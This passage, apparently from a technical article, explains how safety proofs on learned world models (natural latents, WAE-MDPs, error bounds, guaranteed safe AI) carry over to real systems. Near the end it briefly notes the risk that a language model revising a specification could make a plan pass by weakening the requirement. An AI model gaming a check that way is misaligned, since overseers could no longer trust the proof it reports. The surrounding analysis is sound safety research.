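The original goal translates well because the sensors identify the right end. A goal or safety limit that refers to old cell 2 becomes ambiguous, since new cell 3 counts as half inside it.

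De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. He leaves open how to handle continuous states, time steps of different lengths, and new sensors or motors. He also gives no bound on how far the translated utility can be from the intended one. The method accounts for actions, whereas Wentworth and Lorell's theorem concerns only the distribution of observations.

### Checking the conditions inside a network

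In the forum discussion of *Natural Latents*, the authors confirm that mediation has to hold only in each agent's own model, so Alice can check her own latent by calculation. If Bob is a neural network, someone has to find variables inside it that satisfy mediation. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives the example of a researcher who looks for activations that make the first 100 rolls of a die independent of the next 100 in the network's model.

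A recurrent network reads one flip at a time and predicts only from its memory, so its memory after the first batch satisfies mediation by design. If the network predicts the two batches of coin flips correctly, that memory must contain the bias. A transformer can use what it stored for every earlier flip, so the variable that satisfies mediation is much larger.

The theorem shows that a function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists, but it may be very hard to find. For example, Bob's latent could be an encrypted copy of the whole first batch. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. Grounding a safety specification takes the same kind of work. One of the two researchers says on the forum that anyone who tries to apply the results directly to language models is probably "very deeply confused" about abstractions, language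 and agency. Wentworth and Lorell plan to work out the theory of agency before putting it into practice.

### Which parts, and which variables

Whether a latent is natural depends on how you divide the observations. If X₁ is the first coin flip and X₂ is the other 199, X₁ leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the bias, so the bias is far from natural. If the logging software instead copied the first flip into both batches, that flip would be redundant, and every mediating latent would have to include it.

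Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents can agree on a division into parts, and recommend a few large parts over many small ones. A part containing 500 rolls of a die reveals far more about the die's bias than a single roll does. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* applies this idea to dogs, since two random groups of 1,000 dogs give similar estimates of the general properties of dogs even though individual dogs vary.

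Readers of *Natural Latents: The Math* discuss a harder case, in which three boxes contain the same proportion of big doughnuts but only two contain the same proportion of chocolate ones. One reader suggests separating size from flavour, but admits that a search over all such separations might find artificial concepts. Another reply is that the world is already divided into parts, because an agent's sensors and actuators occupy particular places and times. This narrows the choice but does not determine how large the parts should be.

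Another objection, raised in a comment on *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, is that agents have a great many latents, most of them best ignored, and the natural latent conditions may not pick out the important ones. Wentworth replies that different latents are natural over different parts of the world. Those spread over more space and time, such as the common features of cats, are more likely to be relevant, although an agent may have specific reasons to care about a local one, such as the genome of a cat that lives nearby. A commenter then points out that a mouse has to avoid the cat every time, and that the features all cats share may not be what matters most about them. Wentworth's answer is a reasonable rule of thumb, but safety specifications often concern rare, local events.

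A commenter on the 2025 paper also notes that people often care about things that typical sensors don't determine. Engineers can sometimes fix this by adding a sensor. Suppose two independent sensors each report whether a motor is overheating and are wrong 0.1% of the time. If the motor is hot half the time, one reading leaves 0.011 bits of uncertainty, so any latent that explains the agreement between the sensors must contain at least 97% of the information about overheating. If the motor is hot only once in 10,000 readings, overheating has an entropy of 0.0015 bits. Under the theorem, the other agent's latent could then lack up to 0.0010 bits, about two thirds of the information about overheating.

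## Proving a safety property on a learned latent model

A learned model can keep safe and unsafe states apart by including the safety labels in its latent state. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, do this for controllers trained by deep reinforcement learning. They compress the system and its policy into a finite model, check that model exhaustively, and bound the error in the result.

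### From a continuous system to a finite one

The method, WAE-MDP for short, starts with a trained policy and an environment in which to run it. Training produces four parts:

- a state encoder φ, which turns a state into a short string of bits;
- an action decoder ψ, which turns a discrete latent action into a real command;
- a transition model P̄ and a reward model R̄ over the bit strings;
- a *distilled* policy, which imitates the original but takes only the bit string as input.

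In CartPole, the encoder turns the positions and velocities of the cart and pole into nine bits, which gives 512 latent states. Three bits copy the labels for unsafe position, unsafe angle and end of episode, and a network produces the other six.

The encoder copies the labels, so it can't merge a state labelled unsafe with one labelled safe. The labels also protect against collapse, because the model still has to predict when they change.

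The transition model generates the bits one at a time, and each depends on the ones before it. Delgrange and colleagues show why this matters with an example in which a state leads to the goal with probability 1/2 and to each of two unsafe states with probability 1/4. A model that draws each bit independently would give probability 1/4 to states that are both the goal and unsafe, although no such state exists.

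The training objective uses the *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions, which is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. The objective trains the model to reconstruct states, actions and rewards accurately, to predict latent transitions accurately, and to match the states it visits in the long run to those the real system visits.

The guarantees come from *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021), which used a variational autoencoder that tended to collapse. With ordinary sampling of past experience, the paper's CartPole model ended up using two latent states. The 2023 method avoids this collapse and distils policies up to ten times faster.

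### What the model checker computes

The distilled policy fixes the action in each latent state, so the model becomes a finite Markov chain. The checker calculates a discounted probability of failure before the end of the episode. A failure after t steps counts as γᵗ instead of 1, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1.

The calculation is called *value iteration*. Unsafe states get the value 1, the end of the episode gets 0, and every other state repeatedly gets γ times the average value of its possible successors. Suppose a state leads to failure with probability 0.001, to the end of the episode with probability 0.01, and otherwise back to itself. With γ = 0.99, its value rises from 0 to 0.00099, then to 0.00196, and eventually settles at 0.047. The undiscounted probability of failure is 0.091.

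Discounting can therefore make a system look safer than it is. The value reported for CartPole, 0.032, would result if 3.2% of episodes failed immediately, but also if every episode failed after about 343 steps, provided episodes last that long.

### Carrying the result back

Two *local losses* measure how well the latent model matches the real one. They are averages over the states s and latent actions a that occur when the distilled policy runs in the real environment:

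L_R = E |R(s, a) − R̄(φ(s), a)|

L_P = E W(φP(· | s, a), P̄(· | φ(s), a))

The first compares rewards, and the second uses the Wasserstein distance W to compare the distribution of the next state's code with the model's prediction. In a discrete model, any two different codes are at distance 1, so W is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event.

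The losses control a *bisimulation distance*, which is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar. In the version based on labels, states with different labels are at distance 1. For states with the same labels, the distance is γ times the Wasserstein distance between their next-state distributions, with the bisimulation distance itself as the underlying distance between states. For example, if two states differ only in their chance of failing at the next step, 1% versus 3%, their distance is 0.02γ.

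Delgrange and colleagues prove that the average distance between a state and its code is at most

γL_P / (1 − γ).

The same bound applies to the average gap D between the real and latent failure values. After one step, the gap at the next state again averages D, because the long-run distribution of states does not change, and the error in the predicted transition adds at most L_P. Discounting multiplies both by γ, so D ≤ γ(D + L_P), and solving for D gives the bound.

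For expected rewards, the bound is (L_R + γK_V L_P)/(1 − γ), where K_V is an upper bound on how much the latent value function differs between any two latent states.

The table below gives the 2023 results for γ = 0.99. The last column shows the bound on the failure value, calculated from the reported transition losses.

| Environment | Latent states | Transition loss L_P | Failure value in the latent model | Bound on the average gap |
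|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.400 | 0.032 | 39.6 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.382 | 0 | 37.8 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.649 | 0.002 | 64.3 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.131 | 0.070 | 13.0 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.540 | 0.035 | 53.4 |

A failure value lies between 0 and 1, so a bound of 13 or more carries no information. The model checker's answers may still be accurate, but these bounds don't show that they are.

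A smaller discount factor would tighten the bound, but then late failures would hardly count.

| Discount factor | Weight of a failure after 100 steps | Bound for LunarLander's loss of 0.131 | Loss needed for a bound of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Almost 0 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.00003 | 1.2 | 0.0056 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 13 | 0.00051 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 131 | 0.00005 |

### Estimating the loss from samples

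Nobody can compute L_P exactly for an unknown system. Delgrange and colleagues instead average 1 − P̄(next code | present code, action) over T observed steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, this average is within ε of its true mean if

T ≥ ln(4/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, about 22,000 steps are enough. But the bound multiplies the sampling error by γ/(1 − γ) too, so when γ = 0.99, keeping that error's contribution to the failure value below 0.01 takes about 215 million steps. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which in its standard form assumes independent samples, so consecutive steps of one run would provide less evidence than the same number of independent samples.

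The mean of this estimate is an upper bound on L_P and can be far above it. Suppose the model correctly gives two possible next codes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Its true loss is zero, but the estimate averages 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, no matter how much data is used. Even in a deterministic system, sorting continuous states into a finite number of codes can make the next code look random. The losses in the table are upper bounds of this kind, so part of them may reflect randomness that the model predicts correctly.

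Some evidence suggests that the models are more accurate than the bounds imply. The expected return calculated in the latent model differed from the average return in the real environment by 0.04 in LunarLander and 3.7 in CartPole. However, the results table includes this comparison only for returns, not for failures.

Direct testing gives a stronger guarantee for one fixed policy. About 18,400 independent episodes would determine the policy's undiscounted probability of failure to within 0.01, with 95% confidence and without any latent model. Delgrange and colleagues see their method's advantage as providing a model on which a user can check any property, whereas a new property might need new tests. Testing also means running the policy and letting any failures happen. But the method does not yet deliver the advantage they describe, because its bound is above 1.

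### What the guarantee takes as given

The bound depends on several conditions that the method does not establish itself:

- The labels must be correct. In the experiments, formulas compute them from known physical variables, and the encoder receives these variables, not images.
- The guarantee covers the distilled policy, not the original one, and averages over the states that the distilled policy visits.
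- The system must be *ergodic*, so that it settles into one long-run distribution of states. Episodes that restart satisfy this condition, but a machine that can break permanently does not.
- Rewards must be bounded, and for continuous latent states the transitions must also be smooth.

Measuring the gap only as an average over visited states is a serious limitation for safety. If the average gap is D and the policy spends a share ξ of its time in some state, the gap at that state can be as large as D/ξ. With D = 0.01 and an initial state that occurs once in 100 steps, even the gap at the initial state could be 1. The bound on how much two states with the same code can differ also contains the factor 1/ξ(s₁) + 1/ξ(s₂), so it becomes useless for rare states.

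In one DeepMDP theorem, Gelada and colleagues use *global losses*, the largest errors over all states and actions, instead of average errors, so the bound holds for every state. But a finite data set can't show that the largest error is small, and they call measuring it infeasible in large tasks, where data from many regions are often missing. They also prove bounds for the averaged losses and warn that values may be wrong in states the policy rarely visits.

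Their bound on the bisimulation distance shows the role of smoothness. Let K_R and K_P limit how fast the latent rewards and transitions change with the latent state, and let L_R^∞ and L_P^∞ be the global losses. The bisimulation distance between two states is then at most

[(1 − γ)K_R / (1 − γK_P)] · ‖φ(s₁) − φ(s₂)‖ + 2[L_R^∞ + γL_P^∞K_R / (1 − γK_P)].

This requires K_P < 1/γ. For γ = 0.99 and K_R = 1, the factor γK_R/(1 − γK_P) is about 9 when K_P = 0.9, 99 when K_P = 1, and 9,900 when K_P = 1.01. A pole near its unstable balance point, where small differences grow by 10% per step, violates the condition. Gelada and colleagues call the condition relatively strong, but say it is unnecessary when episodes end after a finite number of steps.

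In a discrete model, K_P is at most 1, because both the distance between codes and the total variation distance are at most 1. This removes the smoothness problem, but a prediction that lands on a neighbouring code then counts as completely wrong. That may be one reason the losses in the experiments are so large.

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, acknowledges that current estimates of the error are "conservative and often static". He describes a warehouse robot that trained in the main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the shortcut is used by forklifts, which never appeared in the training data. Delgrange proposes updating the error estimates as the robot gathers data, and treating such routes as uncertified until the estimates have been updated.

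### When a proof carries over

By construction, WAE-MDPs satisfy some of the conditions for transferring a proof, but they leave others to the user. The conditions apply to any learned model. Let U be the set of unsafe states and Ū the set of codes that the verifier treats as unsafe.

1. The code of every unsafe state lies in Ū.
2. No unsafe state shares a code with a safe one.
3. The transition model is correct for every action that the controller may send, in every state that it can reach.
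4. If the model is only approximately correct, a bound on its error holds at each state and step that the proof uses.

Suppose the transitions are exact and the verifier has proved that no path in the model enters Ū. If the real system could reach U, then by the third condition the codes along its path would form a path in the model, and by the first condition the last code would lie in Ū. This contradicts the proof, so the real system can't reach U.

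The argument doesn't use the second condition. If a code stands for both safe and unsafe states, the verifier can treat it as unsafe, and any proof it finds is still valid, though it may no longer find one. In the delivery robot's model with three groups, every group contains hot states, so the verifier would have to treat the whole model as unsafe.

When the transitions are inexact, errors accumulate. If each one-step prediction is within a total variation distance of ε from the truth, the calculated probability of failure within H steps is wrong by at most Hε. With ε = 0.001 and 50 steps, a calculated failure probability of 0.02 guarantees a real one of at most 0.07. An *average* error of 0.001 guarantees much less, because the controller could spend all 50 steps in states with much larger errors.

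In a deterministic system with continuous states, the proof must keep a margin between the predicted path and the unsafe set. After 30 steps, this margin has to be about 10 times the one-step error if errors shrink by 10% per step, 30 times if they stay the same, and 164 times if they grow by 10%.

Predictive equivalence alone guarantees none of the four conditions. We can relabel the latent state without changing any prediction, so correct predictions don't determine where the unsafe set lies in the latent space. A model can also leave out an unsafe state, as model N does in the coin-flip example. A model that predicts correctly from the code alone can merge a safe and an unsafe state only if both lead to the same distribution of future observations, which can happen when the hazard doesn't affect the observations. Logs may also be insufficient to determine the effects of actions, as they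 were for the motor controller that never experimented. Finally, a model that predicts exactly under the logged policy can still be wrong in states that only a new controller would reach.

### What each ambiguity allows a verifier to check

An identifiability theorem narrows the first of these gaps. The remaining ambiguity determines which requirements a verifier can express and how much extra measurement the others need. In the table below, a *labelled state* is one for which someone has measured the physical quantities and recorded the model's latent code.

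| Remaining ambiguity | Checkable without labelled states | Not checkable yet | What would make it checkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | No variable exceeds 5 | The elbow angle stays below 150° | One labelled state in which all the variables have different values |
| Permutation and componentwise change | Each learned variable stays within its recorded range | The elbow angle stays below 150° | Enough labelled states to find the elbow's variable, and some just below and just above 150° |
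| Rotation or reflection | The state stays within a given distance of its starting point | The elbow angle stays below 150° | As many independent labelled states as there are latent variables |
| Bisimulation | Any PCTL requirement about the labels used in training | Any requirement about a quantity on which merged states differ | A new model trained with that quantity as a label |

The last row relies on the earlier result that bisimilar states satisfy the same PCTL formulas. It differs from the other rows because measurements made after training can't separate merged states.

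To see how the rotation row works, suppose the true state consists of a shoulder angle z₁ and an elbow angle z₂ in standardised units, and the model has learned

ẑ₁ = 0.6z₁ − 0.8z₂ and ẑ₂ = 0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂.

The engineer doesn't know these coefficients. She moves the arm to (1, 0) and records the code (0.6, 0.8), then moves it to (1, 1) and records (−0.2, 1.4). The two poses are 1 apart, and so are their codes. She can therefore already check a requirement such as "stay at least 0.5 away from this collision pose" if she has the code of that pose.

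The limit z₂ < 1.5 is different, because it depends on both learned variables. But the two labelled states are enough to recover the rotation. The first code gives the coefficients of z₁, which are 0.6 and 0.8. Subtracting the first code from the second gives the coefficients of z₂, which are −0.8 and 0.6. Because the inverse of a rotation is its transpose, z₂ = −0.8ẑ₁ + 0.6ẑ₂, and the limit becomes

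−0.8ẑ₁ + 0.6ẑ₂ < 1.5.

Suppose the states have N dimensions, and let the columns of Z be N labelled states and the columns of Ẑ their codes. If the matrix Q maps states to codes, then Ẑ = QZ, so Q = ẐZ⁻¹ when the labelled states are linearly independent. This formula recovers any invertible Q, not just a rotation. If the code may also contain a constant shift, one more labelled state is needed.

This works perfectly only without noise. If the second pose had been (1, 0.1) instead of (1, 1), the engineer would have divided the difference between the codes by 0.1, multiplying any recording error by ten. Measuring more states reduces random error, but it doesn't remove the error that arises if the encoder stops acting as a rotation near the limit. Labelled states close to the limit would help detect that problem, but recording them means operating the machine close to danger.

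### Grounding depends on the specification too

Even perfect recovery of the state doesn't guarantee that the specification describes the intended hazard. In the CartPole experiment, the pole is unsafe when it tilts by at least 0.15 radians in either direction. If someone wrote this as "the angle is at least 0.15" and omitted negative angles, a pole that fell the other way would never count as unsafe. All the losses and bounds could still be zero.

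Delgrange and colleagues define failure in LunarLander in two ways. In the main text, the lander fails if it reaches an unsafe position or angle. The formula in the appendix counts any episode that ends without a safe landing as a failure. A lander that hovers until time runs out fails only under the second definition, so the reported value of 0.070 means something different under each.

### Writing the specification on observations

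One could state the requirement in terms of sensor readings instead of latent variables, for example "the thermometer never reads more than 90 °C". Predictively equivalent models give the same probability to a reading above 90 °C, so the verifier can use any of them, whatever their latent variables mean.

This argument holds for the policy that collected the data. It also holds for other policies that use the same information, provided that the original policy used only the recorded readings and actions and gave every action a nonzero probability after every history. The argument does not require identifying the latent state. WAE-MDPs come close to this approach because their labels are functions of the encoder's inputs.

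The approach gives a weaker guarantee when a hazard can occur without appearing in the readings. Suppose a verifier proves that the thermometer reads above 90 °C in at most 0.1% of runs. If the thermometer detects 99% of the runs in which the motor overheats, the motor overheats in at most 0.101% of runs. If it detects half of them, the limit is 0.2%, and if nobody knows the detection rate, there is no useful limit. The coin-flip example is the extreme case, because its outputs have the same distribution whether or not the unsafe state ever occurs.

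The detection rate links the readings to the hidden state, so it is a form of grounding. That rate also has to hold for the new controller. For example, a thermometer on the motor's casing may track slow heating but miss the short peaks that a more aggressive controller causes.

Nobody can write "the arm touches a person" as a formula over camera pixels, so an engineer would train a classifier to recognise contact. The specification would then refer to the classifier's output, and the proof would need a bound on how often the classifier misses contact in the situations the controller creates.

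Observation-level specifications are therefore better when a sensor measures the hazard directly and reliably, because they don't require interpreting the latent variables. For other hazards, they require validating one detector instead of identifying the latent state. This narrower problem is often easier, but it requires examples where we know whether the hazard occurred.

### Guaranteed safe AI

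In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and others proposed a framework called *guaranteed safe AI*. It combines a world model that describes how an AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification. The proof is relative to the world model, so when that model is learned, the four conditions above determine what the proof implies about the real world.

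Delgrange says his 2026 agenda aligns with this proposal. He criticises the usual practice of verifying a policy only after training, since the verification result may no longer apply once the environment or the goal changes. In his design, verification continues during learning, and the agent collects more data or rejects a policy change when its safety margin shrinks.

One route is *safe policy improvement*, in which the learner keeps a set of models consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it performs at least as well as the old one in all of them. The same idea could make a safety proof valid without full identifiability, because the proof would hold whichever model in the set is true. The result would be weaker, however. For the family of coin-flip models, the proof could show only that the system spends at most half its time in the unsafe state. The set must also contain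 the true model, which is hard to ensure if some hidden states are unknown. Delgrange reports that existing methods of this kind need a lot of data and don't scale to general state spaces. Recent work, including his own, extends the theory to deep reinforcement learning, but not yet to practical algorithms that use the world model to choose actions.

He also proposes that a language model write the world model as a program for a probabilistic model checker. When the warehouse robot meets a blocked corridor, for instance, the language model would revise the specification and the program, the checker would look for violations, and the robot would test the resulting plan and report new observations. The program's variables have names, which makes it easier to state requirements about them. But a variable called "forklift present" is only useful if it is true when a forklift is there, and the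 checker can't test that from the program alone.

Letting the language model revise the specification also creates a risk that a plan passes the check only because the requirement has become weaker. Delgrange acknowledges that gradual changes in the specification or the abstraction can amplify errors. His paper sets out a research agenda and doesn't test the complete loop.
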